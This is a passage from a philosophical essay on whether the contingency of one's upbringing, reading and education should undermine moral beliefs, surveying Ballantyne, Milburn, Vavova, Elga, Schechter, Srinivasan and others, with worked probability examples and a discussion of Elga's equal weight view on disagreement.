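None of these researchers isolated the effect of reading. The students also had teachers and classmates, and the judges spent two weeks at a beachside hotel with eminent economists. Still, the results support a modest version of the claim that a person who had read different books would have different values. Reading and teaching changed some opinions, and sometimes conduct, but most of the Riverside students would probably have given the same answer about meat in either group.

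An assigned essay, like other teaching, can supply good reasons for the belief it produces. Schwitzgebel and colleagues could not tell how much of the change came from argument rather than emotion or social influence. If Rachels's argument changed a student's mind, she can defend her view by repeating the argument, though she may still wonder about the readings she was not assigned.

### Sammy in the library

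The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne presents this difficulty in *The Significance of Unpossessed Evidence* (2015) and *Knowing Our Limits* (2019). In one of his examples, Sammy believes that people can have free will even if determinism is true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Years ago, in graduate school, she studied a dozen articles and a couple of books on the question. Now she notices several dozen relevant titles in a library, most of which she has not read. She knows that some of the unread ones contain arguments against her view, but she does not know what those arguments are.

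*Unpossessed evidence* is evidence that bears on a question but that a person does not have. Ballantyne thinks that reflecting on it can make a belief unreasonable, even if the person cannot name a single objection that she has failed to answer. One of his arguments, applied to Sammy, runs as follows:

1. If Sammy has reason to think that she has very likely missed a defeater for her belief, then she has a defeater for it, unless something else she knows cancels that defeater.
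2. The unread books give her reason to think that she has very likely missed one.
3. Nothing else she knows cancels it.
4. Her belief therefore has a defeater that nothing cancels, and she should not hold it as she did before.

Joe Milburn, another philosopher, rejects the second step if it depends only on how much Sammy has not read. He describes Isa, a historian of philosophy who knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease. She has read almost none of the medical research, but that gives her no reason to expect that an unread paper would overturn her belief. Nearly everyone lacks most of the evidence on nearly every question, whether or not their beliefs would survive the rest of it, so Isa cannot infer from her lack of reading whether her own belief would survive.

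Ballantyne also argues from the way in which people come by their evidence. He calls a sample of evidence *fair* if every possible sample of the same size was equally likely to be selected:

1. If Sammy has reason to doubt that her evidence is a fair sample, or to suspend judgement about whether it is, then she has a defeater for the belief she based on it.
2. She does have such a reason, since her teachers were far more likely to set some works than others.
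3. Nothing else she knows cancels this defeater.
4. Her belief therefore has a defeater that nothing cancels.

Milburn rejects the first step. Twelve articles and two books drawn at random from everything ever written about free will would probably be mediocre. Sammy would do better to read twelve classic articles and two classic books that specialists on opposing sides had recommended, even though these would not be a fair sample. Proportions also matter less for arguments than for opinion polls, because one good argument can outweigh a hundred bad ones. A sample that matches the proportions of the literature can therefore still mislead Sammy about which view the evidence supports.

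Ballantyne's third argument requires even less. He suggests that a person's belief is in trouble if she has evidence that *some* body of evidence contains a defeater for it. Milburn thinks this would prove too much. Someone who knows little economics might read an objection to government deficits, then an objection to that objection, and end up with no opinion. Economists might still have good evidence about deficits.

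Milburn still thinks that unread works can threaten a belief. In his main example, Pat, a clever 16-year-old, reads a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, spends months looking for a flaw in it, and becomes a convinced behaviourist. Behaviourists hold, roughly, that psychologists should explain what people do by conditioning, not by inner mental states. Then Pat hears that Noam Chomsky has attacked Skinner's position and convinced some psychologists and linguists. She has not read Chomsky, but she can no longer be as sure as she was.

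Milburn explains Pat's situation by describing Chomsky as a *respectable inquirer*, someone with a reasonable chance of interpreting the evidence correctly and so of being right. On Milburn's account, to believe something outright is to take it for granted in all one's reasoning. If Pat were entitled to take behaviourism for granted, she could reason that any argument against it must be misleading and that she need not bother with Chomsky. But she should not dismiss a serious scholar that way, so Milburn concludes that she is not entitled to believe behaviourism outright, although she may still think it likely.

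The same reasoning is acceptable when the opponent is not respectable. Someone who finds a Victorian book of proofs that the earth is flat can put it back unopened. The argument requires only that Chomsky might well be right and has arguments Pat has not seen. He need not be her *epistemic peer*, someone as likely as she is to be right.

Pat could recover her outright belief if she had an independent reason to discount the unread work. A reliable expert might tell her that Chomsky's arguments fail, or she might learn that Skinner had already answered them. She cannot rely on Skinner's original case for behaviourism, because that is what Chomsky disputes. Her record of answering critics would help only if she had answered a good number of them and had reason to think the rest were similar.

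Milburn expects few people to have such reasons for their convictions about ethics, religion or politics. Jane has probably not read the best defences of eating meat, nor Eric the best attacks on it. On Milburn's argument, each may lean towards a view but not take it for granted. Their ignorance favours neither side. But if Jane reads the strongest works against her view and finds good answers to them, while Eric reads nothing, she has the symmetry-breaker that Mill recommended to the churchman.

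In ethics, though, people may struggle to agree on whose books deserve this attention. A respectable inquirer must have a real chance of reaching the truth. If Jane thinks that people who defend factory farming have taught themselves to ignore suffering, she may treat their books like the proofs that the earth is flat. Eric may dismiss her favourite authors as sentimental. Neither can appeal to an author's record of being right, because judging that record, as with Jane's childhood, requires first deciding which moral beliefs are true.

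### Nine works for and one against

Milburn is right that a random sample makes a poor reading list. But students can misuse a good list by treating the number of works on each side as evidence of what most authors think.

Suppose a lecturer thinks that eating meat is wrong and always assigns nine works that agree with her and one that disagrees. A student notices that nine of the ten works she has read condemn eating meat, and she infers that most of the literature does. But she would have seen the same split however the rest of the literature was divided. If she previously thought it equally likely that 60 per cent or 40 per cent of the literature condemned eating meat, the tally gives her no reason to change her mind.

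Now suppose she draws ten works at random from a very large library, and exactly nine condemn eating meat. If 60 per cent of the library's works condemn it, the probability of this result is 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4, or about 4 per cent. If only 40 per cent do, the probability is 10 × 0.4⁹ × 0.6, or about 0.16 per cent. The result is about 26 times as likely in the first case. If she initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, she should now be about 96 per cent confident that most of the works condemn eating meat.

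That is a conclusion about authors, and the student can infer something about meat from it only to the extent that these authors tend to be right. She might learn more about the question itself from the lecturer's list, because it might contain better arguments. Her mistake was to count the works on the list instead of weighing their arguments.

The Riverside classes show that a reading list may be a poor guide to the state of a debate. The students read an essay against eating meat and none in favour, although their teaching assistants raised objections in discussion. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that philosophers who write about eating meat widely agree that it is better for most North Americans to eat less factory-farmed meat. But they also explain that lecturers often assign a reading on one side because most students are likely to disagree with it. A student cannot use a list chosen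 for that reason to estimate what philosophers think, because it depends on what the lecturer expects students to think.

A biased reading list can mislead people even if every work on it is accurate. A textbook might describe ten real market crashes and leave out the years of growth between them. A student who checks each account will find no mistakes, but may still get the wrong idea of how markets behave. If she knows that officials chose the examples to make her suspicious of markets, she should still take the crashes into account, but expect that the officials left out facts favorable to markets.

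### What more reading can cure

Sammy might worry that she has missed an important argument, that someone gave her a biased selection of books, or that the books she read first have shaped how she judges the rest. Each worry needs a different response.

If she has missed an argument, she can read it. She does not need to read every book, because a good survey or an honest critic could direct her to the main objections. Authors will keep producing new objections, so she can never be certain that she has seen them all. But if book after book contains objections she has already answered, the books she has not read give her less reason to doubt her values.

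If a student's reading list was biased, reading more helps only when she changes how she chooses the works. A lecturer who sets nine works on one side and one on the other could also set ninety and ten. The student would learn no more about the balance of the literature from the longer list, and she might become more confident because she would feel well read. She would do better to ask an able opponent for the strongest works against her view. She can also correct her estimate of the balance without more reading if she finds out how the lecturer drew up the list.

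A book that changes its reader's standards is harder to deal with. The economics course for judges may have had this effect. Its teachers presented economics as a general way of thinking and the programme included little criminal law, yet judges gave harsher sentences afterwards. They may have learned a new test of what makes a ruling good and applied it to cases that the course had barely covered. Ash and colleagues also mention a rival explanation, that the course may have brought judges into contact with conservative legal networks.

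Suppose the first explanation is correct, and one judge takes the course before reading a book that defends prison as a way to reform offenders. He asks how many crimes this would prevent and at what cost, and he finds the book vague. A second judge reads the same book first and is impressed. When she takes the course, she thinks the economists have overlooked what punishment does to the person punished. The two judges still disagree about which arguments are good, even though both have now met the same ones and neither has had a more biased selection.

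A third book may not help, because each judge will assess it by standards that earlier reading instilled. Richard Rorty's "ironist", who doubts the vocabulary in which she describes her life, has a similar worry. Some philosophers would say that both judges' standards could be rational. Neither judge can find out what he or she would have thought after reading the works in the other order, because a first reading cannot be repeated.

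New standards can also be better than the old ones. Someone who learns statistics will read medical studies differently, and she can defend the change by pointing to mistakes she used to make and now avoids. A judge can sometimes defend a change in a similar way. If he values punishment because it deters crime, he may read research suggesting that swift and certain punishment deters people more than severe punishment does. He would then have reason to shorten his sentences without giving up the standard he learned on the course. But if neither judge's standards face a problem like this, both could read everything in the library and still disagree.

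## The subject who may have been primed: when may one count oneself lucky?

A judge who suspects that an economics course gave him his standards could call the course a stroke of luck, since without it, he might say, he would still be deciding cases badly. The judge who read the book on prison first can say the same about her book. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when people may reply this way, and begins with a case in which someone may not.

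A volunteer in an experiment watches a short video and then reads data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly people. She knew nothing about the subject beforehand, but she finds overwhelming evidence in the data that they do, and buys her grandmother a puppy even though her grandmother hates animals. The experimenters then write to tell her that half of the volunteers saw a video with subliminal cues that pushed them towards one interpretation of the data, and that all of them adopted it. The other half saw a video without cues. The experimenters will not tell her which video she saw.

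The volunteer might reply that pet therapy does work, that she could see this from the data, and that she was therefore lucky to get the harmless video. An experimenter who has read the same data and agrees with her could also say "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" Vavova thinks only the experimenter would be reasonable. Either of them could have been primed, but the volunteer has evidence that the chance she was is about one in two, while for the experimenter it is a bare possibility, like the possibility that her parents adopted her and never told her.

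Brain-in-a-vat cases show the same contrast. If a friend remarks over coffee that you might both be brains in vats, you have learned nothing. But if she confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat and give it the experience of having coffee with her, you have a new reason to doubt that the coffee is real.

### The email in numbers

Some invented figures show how much confidence the volunteer should lose. Suppose that before reading the data she thought it equally likely that pet therapy works and that it doesn't. Primed volunteers always conclude that it works, whatever the truth. Unprimed volunteers reach that conclusion 90 per cent of the time if it works and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Before the email arrives, she assumes that she read the data normally, so her confidence should be

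0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

After the email, she has to allow for both groups. If the therapy works, the probability that a volunteer concludes that it does is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Her confidence should now be

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55) ≈ 0.63.

It stays above 0.5 because she may have seen the harmless video, in which case her conclusion is good evidence. But reaching that conclusion is also mild evidence that she was primed, so the chance that she saw the harmless video is now less than half. Suppose 400 volunteers each read about a different treatment, and half of the treatments work. Then 300 volunteers would decide that their treatment works, and 200 of those would come from the primed group.

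The volunteer would also gain little by assuming what she wants to prove. Among the 200 volunteers whose treatment works, 190 would say so, but only 90 of those 190 would be unprimed. So even if she could assume that pet therapy works, the chance that she escaped priming would be only about 47 per cent.

Vavova adds that a higher chance of priming should worry the volunteer more. If the experimenters had primed 70 per cent of the group, her confidence should fall to about 0.57, and if they had primed 30 per cent, to about 0.72. The experimenter has a negligible chance of having been primed, so she can stay at about 0.9.

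The volunteer can easily remedy this by showing the data to someone who never saw either video. Jane and Eric cannot do the equivalent, because everyone they might ask has had an upbringing too.

### A lenient principle and a strict one

Vavova draws the Good Independent Reason Principle from this case. To the extent that a person has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about something, she must revise her confidence, insofar as she can. As in Aisha's case, an independent reason cannot rely on the disputed belief or on the evidence and arguments for it. "Mistaken" covers being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. The principle includes "insofar as she can" because people sometimes learn that something has distorted their thinking without learning in which direction.

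She contrasts this lenient principle with a strict one, the No Independent Reason Principle, under which a person must revise her beliefs to the extent that she *lacks* good independent reason to think she is not mistaken about such matters. The strict principle leads to general scepticism. Someone who believes she has hands would need a reason to think she is not a brain in a vat, and the reason could not come from her senses, because a brain in a vat would have the same experiences. She has no such reason, so she would have to lose confidence in that belief and in nearly all her others. The strict principle also makes no distinction between the experimenter and the volunteer, since neither can rule out priming without relying on judgement that priming might have affected.

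Roger White concluded that people must sometimes be allowed to endorse their own reasoning from within to avoid scepticism. Vavova thinks this concedes too much. The lenient principle also avoids scepticism, because the mere possibility of being in a vat is no reason to believe that one is, and it still forbids the volunteer to reassure herself by rereading her own conclusion. In *The Epistemology of Enculturation*, Joshua White (2016) reaches a compatible conclusion about culture in general, that neither a culture's influence on someone's belief nor her recognising that influence is enough to make the belief unjustified.

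Vavova tests the lenient principle on several versions of Cohen's worry that he accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction because he studied at Oxford. In one version, a chef at either Oxford or Harvard secretly sprinkles antidepressants on the food, and these sometimes cause false beliefs that no fact can shift. Cohen does not know which university it was. He is in the volunteer's position and should lose confidence.

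In another version of the case, Quine, at Harvard, is very charismatic and A. J. Ayer, at Oxford, is boring. Cohen learns in a psychology class that students tend to adopt the opinions of charismatic teachers. This gives him a reason to trust Oxford's influence more than Harvard's, and the reason doesn't depend on the analytic/synthetic distinction. He may count himself lucky to have gone to Oxford, even if only Oxford offered the psychology class.

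In his actual situation, which involved neither drugs nor a dull Ayer, Cohen thought the two universities equally good at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind. But if there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one of these equally good universities was producing graduates who were wrong about it, and Cohen could be one of them. Vavova concludes that he must revise his belief. He may not argue that Harvard must be the worse place to study because it would have led him to deny a truth.

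This conclusion depends on Cohen having a reason to think the universities are equally good. Jane may have no such reason about upbringings, since nobody knows how often a Jain childhood or a farm childhood leads to moral error. Saying that her ignorance should also leave her at fifty-fifty would mistake ignorance for a measured chance of error. Requiring her to lose confidence whenever she cannot show that her upbringing was the better one would bring back the strict principle and the scepticism it leads to.

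### Which kind of luck an upbringing is

It may seem that luck of any kind should disqualify a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several philosophers who say that a lucky guess is not knowledge, or that luck and knowledge are incompatible. But Pritchard, in *Epistemic Luck*, distinguishes several kinds of luck and argues that some of them are harmless. The main kinds are these:

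- *Content luck*: the belief is about a lucky event, as when someone knows that her neighbour won the lottery.
- *Capacity luck*: the person is lucky to have the abilities she used. A falling branch narrowly misses her eyes, and a moment later she sees a bird.
- *Evidential luck*: she is lucky to come across the evidence. In an example of Robert Nozick's, a bystander recognises a fleeing bank robber as Jesse James because his mask slips.
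- *Veritic luck*: given how she formed the belief, it is luck that the belief is true. She reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right.
- *Reflective luck*: given only what she can know by reflection, it is luck that her belief is true, whatever the real connection between her belief and the facts.

Veritic luck is the kind that prevents knowledge. In his 2005 book *Epistemic Luck*, Pritchard argues that an account of knowledge can exclude it by requiring *safety*, roughly, that the person could not easily have gone wrong by forming her belief in that way. He thinks reflective luck is also troubling, and that no account of knowledge can eliminate it.

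A good upbringing mostly provides capacity luck and evidential luck. If Jane's family taught her to notice distress in animals, she was lucky in the same way as a child with a good music teacher, and nobody thinks less of a musician's ear because her parents could have hired a different teacher. To challenge Jane's values, a critic has to show that she also has veritic luck.

That is harder than it looks, because many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. If so, there is no nearby situation in which Jane's belief is false. Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, explains how a belief in such a truth can still be lucky. Suppose someone bad at arithmetic guesses that 236 plus 582 is 818. The sum could not have been different, but they could easily have guessed another answer. So the critic should ask whether Jane could easily have reached the opposite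 belief by a similar method.

As with Srinivasan's feminist and her critic, the answer depends on how one describes the method. Eric also believed what his parents taught him, but he may not have attended to what animals feel.

The volunteer's case shows that escaping veritic luck is not always enough. Suppose she did see the harmless video and read the data well. Her belief is then well connected to the truth, but she should still lower her confidence to 0.63, because after the email she can't tell that she was one of the lucky ones.

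### Dworkin's piece of luck

In *Objectivity and Truth*, Ronald Dworkin (1996) takes a position close to quietism. He imagines a well-off man who supports higher taxes to help the poor and takes some pride in this, because the taxes would cost him money. Then scientists prove that people only ever act from self-interest, often unconsciously, so the man must accept that he holds his opinion because it benefits him in some hidden way. Dworkin says that the man has no reason, so far, to change his mind, because his arguments were about what justice requires, not about his motives. He may count himself lucky that his interests led him to the truth, just as he may count himself lucky in his culture if he realises that another would have given him other views.

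Dworkin compares this man to theologians of predestination, who thought that people see the truth only if God has chosen them. They still believed they were among the chosen, although they knew that people who weren't chosen could believe the same about themselves.

This argument is aimed at a sceptic who infers from psychology that no moral opinion is true, and it seems right against that sceptic. But the volunteer's email gives her a reason to be less confident, even though it doesn't show that pet therapy is useless either, and Dworkin has less to say against reasons of that kind. Vavova objects that, on his view, someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine could keep the belief and call the hypnosis lucky. Dworkin accepted consequences of this sort in later work.

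Dworkin also argues that the man has to have some opinion about taxes because he has to vote. But people can vote on an opinion they hold with 63 per cent confidence. Dworkin also allows that when people cannot explain why others went wrong, they should be "less judgmental, more modest", which suggests that the history of a conviction can matter to how someone holds it.

### A coin toss and a belief in God

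Adam Elga thinks only some people may call themselves lucky. In a 2008 conference talk, *Lucky to be rational*, he proposes telling them apart by asking whether the chance influence on someone's views put her at risk of violating her own standards of reasoning.

Elga imagines two ways in which Oxford might have influenced its students. In the first, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards, but students at each defer too much to the local experts and so accept arguments they would otherwise call flawed. A student who learns this should lose confidence, as Aisha should when she notices her altitude. In the second, the two universities teach different standards, and their students apply them perfectly. Oxford's influence then gives a student no special reason to think he has reasoned badly by his own standards, and Elga says he may keep his view. The judge whose course taught him a new test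 for sentencing may be in this second situation.

Such a student might still feel uneasy, because at most one of the two opposed views can be justified. He therefore had at least a 50 per cent chance of acquiring an unjustified one, and he has no independent reason to think he was lucky. Elga replies that this is only a more vivid form of general scepticism. Some coherent outlooks are unjustified, and nobody has independent reason to think hers is not one of them. Anyone who can reject the sceptic's inference from "no independent reason" to "no good reason" can reject it here too.

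But the uneasy student can point to a specific chance of error, which the general sceptic cannot. Elga sets that figure aside in his comparison, although it is what separates the volunteer from the experimenter. One can reject the strict principle, and with it general scepticism, and still think that a 50 per cent chance of error should worry the student.

Elga also argues from a case about twins, Jack and Jill. When the twins were infants, their parents tossed a coin to decide which of them would get a drug that makes arguments for God seem persuasive and which would get one with the opposite effect. Jill got the first and believes in God. Years later, her parents show her the drugs, a film of the coin toss and an old newspaper report. Elga thinks it would be absurd for her to deny that the coin toss shaped her opinion. But if no reasonable person could hold a judgement while believing that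 a coin toss had determined it, then no reasonable person could ever learn this about a judgement she currently holds. Since people surely can learn this, Elga concludes that it must sometimes be reasonable to say "I got lucky".

He denies that this would also rescue someone whose friend tossed a coin over whether to put her brain in a vat. People can step back from how things look and correct for it, as drivers do when a mirror carries a warning that objects may be closer than they appear, but they can't do the same with the opinion they reach after considering everything.

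The argument about Jill also leaves her the option of becoming undecided about God while accepting that a coin had determined what she was *inclined* to believe. Elga excludes this by supposing that the treatments also fix what the twins conclude after hearing about them. That guarantees that Jill will go on believing, but it does not show that it is reasonable for her to do so.

### Schechter on lucky standards

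Joshua Schechter, who commented on Elga's talk, argues in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation* that even someone who has followed her own standards perfectly may have to revise her opinions, because those standards may require it. Most people prefer theories that explain striking facts to theories that treat them as coincidences. Being generally right about a large subject, such as morality, would be striking. If she learns that she could be right only by accident, she has to deny that it was an accident, deny that being right is striking, or become less sure that she is right. Schechter thinks she will usually be under some pressure to become less sure, and so to have less confidence in her particular opinions.

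Schechter supports this with two cases. Suppose you believe that there are many coherent sets of standards, that only one is correct, and that God gave you yours. It would be much less unsettling to think that God chose the correct set out of kindness than that he chose by tossing coins. You have no independent proof of your standards in either case, so Elga's diagnosis cannot explain the difference. He says that in the first case you can explain, at least to your own satisfaction, why you got things right.

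Some philosophers object to moral realism on the grounds that, if evolution shaped people's moral beliefs, realists could explain the accuracy of those beliefs only as luck. Schechter also points out that, if Elga were correct, realists could simply accept the luck. He does not treat this as a refutation of Elga's view, but he thinks one would need a very good reason to dismiss such arguments so easily.

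But an explanation that has to satisfy only the believer is easy to find. Jane can say she grew up among people who paid close attention to animals, and that this is how people learn what animals are owed. Eric can say that working with cattle every day cured him of sentimentality. Schechter's demand therefore does little to decide between them. It does separate both of them from Jill, because a coin has no tendency to pick out the truth, whereas parents usually try to teach their children what they think is right and sometimes have good reasons for thinking it.

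### Luck that only an outsider can see

Externalists in epistemology say that whether a belief is justified depends partly on facts outside the believer's mind, such as whether a reliable process produced it. Internalists say it depends only on the believer's mental states. Externalism gives people with a good upbringing their strongest defence, because an upbringing can lead someone to the truth even if she can't prove that it did.

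Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, defends the view with stories about prejudice. Charles, from a working-class family, joins an Oxford college, where colleagues marvel that he is well-spoken and nickname him "Chavvy Charles". He complains to the Master, who is also from a working-class family and whose judgement he trusts. The Master tells him he is being oversensitive. Charles cannot explain why the Master would be wrong, but he still believes the college is prejudiced. In the story he detects such prejudice reliably, and Srinivasan thinks he still knows it is there.

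Radha, who lives in rural India, believes that she deserves the beatings her husband gives her. Everyone she respects agrees, and her own careful reflection supports the belief. Srinivasan holds that her belief is excusable but unjustified, because patriarchal ideas have cut her off from the moral facts. An internalist finds it harder to call the belief unjustified, since Radha has done her best with the evidence and testimony she has.

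In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan describes, without endorsing it, a more general view that people may know things because of a lucky upbringing. She suggests that many people resist this view because they think it unfair for moral knowledge to depend on birth. Part of her answer is that doing well differs from deserving praise. Someone who can see has knowledge that a brain in a vat lacks, but nobody praises that person for not being in a vat. She also notes that demands for independent confirmation are themselves philosophical opinions, and that people's views on them seem to vary with where they studied. A sceptic who distrusts opinions that vary in this way should also distrust his own demand, although, as she says, this does not prove his conclusion false.

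Schwarz doubts that the stories support externalism at all. Johnson King (2022), in *Radical internalism*, agrees with Srinivasan that pernicious ideology distorts people's evidence and their ways of forming beliefs, but denies that this is a reason to prefer externalism.

The stories are also hard to apply to oneself. Readers know that Charles is reliable because the author tells them. A colleague who really was oversensitive could dismiss the Master in the same words and feel just as sure. If externalism is correct and Jane's childhood did attune her to what animals are owed, she can justifiably say that her reasons are better than Eric's, so their grounds are not symmetrical. But Eric may be the one who was attuned correctly in childhood, and neither of them can use externalism to find out.

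### When the disputed value is basic

To evaluate a moral belief independently, a person needs other beliefs to test it against. If Jane doubts only that eating meat is wrong, she can examine the doubt with her other moral beliefs, for instance that cruelty is bad and that convenience is a poor excuse for it. But if she doubts whether any creature's suffering matters, she has to set most of those beliefs aside too.

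Vavova considers an extreme version in which everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess his reliability independently, he would have to set aside all his beliefs, and then he could not assess anything. Under the strict principle, he should lose confidence because he cannot carry out the assessment. Under the lenient principle, he need not, since he has no independent reason to think himself mistaken. Vavova thinks the lenient principle gives the right result, because evidence counts as evidence only against a background that one takes for granted. Some philosophers call such background commitments hinges.

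This result is awkward when applied to values. Suppose a woman cares about honesty, kindness and fairness for separate reasons, while a man in a sect derives all his values from obedience to its leader. She can use some of her values to examine the others and may find grounds for doubt. He has no independent value by which to examine obedience, so the lenient principle may require less of him than of her, even though his upbringing looks worse.

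The consequence is milder in practice, because no single value supports all of a person's beliefs. The man in the sect also knows something about money, persuasion and vanity. He can notice that the leader profits from obedience, that members never hear from critics, and that people taught ordinary facts this way often get them wrong. These observations don't rely on a moral premise, and together they give him an independent reason for doubt.

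Evidence of this kind can show that an upbringing was bad more easily than it can show that one was good. Two families might both be honest and patient and encourage questions, yet one might teach that only human suffering matters and the other that all suffering does. Once the children set aside their views about suffering, they can't work out which family was right from how they were taught.

Suppose a coin flip decided which of two families raised a child, each family taught a different view, and one of the two views had to be correct. She could still put her chance of having been taught the correct one at one half. The lenient principle would then seem to require her to lose much of her confidence even in a basic value, while Elga would let her stand by that value if she had followed her own standards. In an ordinary childhood there are no such known odds, so the lenient principle does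 not require Jane to give up her values.

Some people would say their deepest values are more like preferences than beliefs, and then it is unclear what it would mean for those values to be mistaken. The philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2013) reports that Elga has also discussed preferences that come from a suspicious source. He thinks the source alone is no compelling reason to reassess a preference, and that a better reason is a conflict with something one cares about more, as when a person likes flashy clothes but hates being embarrassed in front of friends. Suspicious influences often go together with such conflicts, which is why people tend to blame the influence. Jane can check whether her concern for animals conflicts with anything she values more, and Eric can check his own values in the same way. Both may find no conflict.

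## Two friends who disagree about abortion: does contingency add anything to disagreement?

A person whose values are consistent with one another may still have an intelligent friend who rejects them. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) describes two such friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions too. Elga does not mention how either of them came to her views, so the case shows what disagreement alone requires, apart from any facts about upbringing.

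### The equal weight view

Elga defends the *equal weight view*, which he introduces with a horse race. You and a friend are judging the race, and you think beforehand that if you disagree about the winner, you are both equally likely to be mistaken. Horse A then seems to you to win, while Horse B seems to her to win. On the equal weight view, you should be 50 per cent confident that you are right, however clearly you seemed to see Horse A win.

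Suppose instead that you could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that you were right. After 100 such disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 and your friend in about 30. You could then conclude that you are the better judge without ever seeing an official result. Elga thinks this is absurd, even if you did judge the races better, because comparing your verdicts with hers gives you no evidence that you did.

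On this view, you should be as confident as you would have expected to be before thinking about the question, given what you later learn about the circumstances. This is not always 50 per cent. If you know that your friend can't think clearly in hot weather, you may favour your own verdict on a hot day. In David Christensen's restaurant example, you calculate that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner, and your friend says $280. Before doing the sum, you would have expected that if her answer seemed insane to you, the mistake would be hers, so you may stay confident. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and in past disputes like this each of you has turned out to be wrong half the time, you should be 50 per cent confident.

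### Why Ann need not move

To apply the view to abortion, Ann must set aside her reasoning about abortion and ask how likely Beth would be to get the answer right. Ann still has her opinions about souls, infants and rights, and they lead her to consider Beth a poor judge of such matters. So Ann does not count Beth as an epistemic peer on abortion, even if she thinks Beth is clever and honest.

Suppose Ann thinks that she gets questions of this kind right 80 per cent of the time and that Beth gets them right only 40 per cent of the time. Suppose also that she started out undecided and treats their two judgements as independent. Once she learns that they disagree, her confidence in her own answer should be

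0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.86.

The disagreement has made Ann *more* confident, since she was 80 per cent sure before she heard Beth's view. Elga accepts this consequence. If Ann thought Beth was right 60 per cent of the time, her confidence should fall to about 73 per cent. If she thought they were equally reliable, it should fall to 50 per cent.

But Beth can do the same calculation. She thinks Ann is wrong about souls, infants and rights, so she may end up 86 per cent confident that Ann is wrong about abortion. Both have followed the equal weight view correctly, and a bystander who knew only their calculations would have no reason to side with either.

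One might object that Ann isn't entitled to think Beth less reliable because of her views on related questions, since they disagree about those too, and that Ann should set all these questions aside together. Elga replies that once Ann has set aside so much of her moral and political outlook, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. In his comparison, it makes sense to ask what you think of Jennifer Lopez apart from what the tabloids say, but not what you think of her apart from your belief that the Earth exists. Ann may still respect Beth's judgement of films or her skill at mathematics, but Ann's view of whether such abilities go with good moral judgement depends on her own ethics.

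This reply shows that the equal weight view does not require Ann to suspend judgement about the cluster. It does not show that she is right to be confident, because the view does not imply anything about how confident she should be in such a case.

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, similarly argues that if Ann may not use her disputed beliefs to dismiss Beth, she may not use them to establish that Beth is her peer either, and without them she may have very little to go on. Vavova compares this to disagreeing with someone about the cause of a leaking ceiling when all you know about them is that they are human. You have no good reason to think they are either worse than you at diagnosing leaks or as good as you. She accepts that people may need to become agnostic about questions such as torture and the death penalty, where the evidence may be poor or political bias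 may be strong, but she thinks this is reasonable and falls far short of general moral scepticism.

An awkward result of both accounts is that Ann owes the most deference to the people least likely to challenge her. If a friend who shares nearly all her politics disagrees with her about abortion, she should take that seriously, but she may discount the disagreement of Beth, who rejects all of it. Elga denies that this means ignoring her opponents, because Ann must still listen to Beth's arguments with an open mind and may discount only the fact that Beth disagrees.

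### Sidgwick and the missing check

Henry Sidgwick had set a stricter standard in *The Methods of Ethics*. He wrote that if my judgement conflicts with someone else's, and I have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than myself, then comparing the two judgements must leave me neutral, at least for a time. On Elga's view, Ann should suspend judgement only if she thinks Beth is equally likely to be right. Sidgwick's condition can apply even when she has no opinion about that, because it requires only that she have no more reason to suspect Beth than herself. Whether it applies to Ann depends on which reasons she may use. If she may use her views about souls and rights, she has plenty of reason to suspect Beth.

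The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks people need something better than reasons of that kind. In a 2008 paper, she argued that our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions meet Sidgwick's condition and are therefore not knowledge. Evolution is also publicly controversial, but experts agree about it, and laypeople can tell who the experts are. McGrath sees no uncontroversial, independent way to check who is getting things right in ethics. Studying moral philosophy has not brought philosophers into agreement, and different cultures admire different sages. There may be moral experts, and Ann may be one, but neither she nor anyone else is in a position to know it.

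Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, accepts some version of the equal weight view but rejects the Moral Peer View, his name for the claim that people should regard everyone else as their peer on moral questions. He points out that anyone who held both views would have to defer to majorities. In a 2014 Gallup poll, Americans were so divided over abortion that Ann and Beth would both have to more or less suspend judgement. But a large majority thought human cloning wrong. Sherman tentatively thinks nothing is inherently wrong with it, so he would have to become highly confident of the opposite. If he also counted people in other countries and past centuries, he might have to doubt that women should be treated as men's equals.

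Elga is less worried by deference to majorities. If 99 people whom Ann counts as peers have independently reached the opposite conclusion, he thinks their judgement should far outweigh hers, just as it would if they were checking her arithmetic. But he does not think everyone is Ann's peer.

Sherman also notices a gap in McGrath's argument. Even if Ann can't identify any moral experts, she might still have reason to think that Beth is more likely to be mistaken. McGrath had already allowed that people may discount opponents who rely entirely on fallacious arguments. After criticism from Nathan King, she also accepted that abolitionists had good reason to distrust their opponents' judgement, since many people had a financial interest in the slave trade. Nobody has an independent check showing that money distorts moral judgement in particular, but it distorts judgement on so many other subjects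 that people may reasonably expect the same in ethics.

McGrath's remaining challenge was to find a *current* controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman responds with same-sex marriage and the equal treatment of women, tentatively arguing that many supporters can justifiably find more reason to suspect error in most of their opponents than in themselves. Such a diagnosis could break the symmetry, because people can recognise misinformation or a financial motive without first deciding the moral question.

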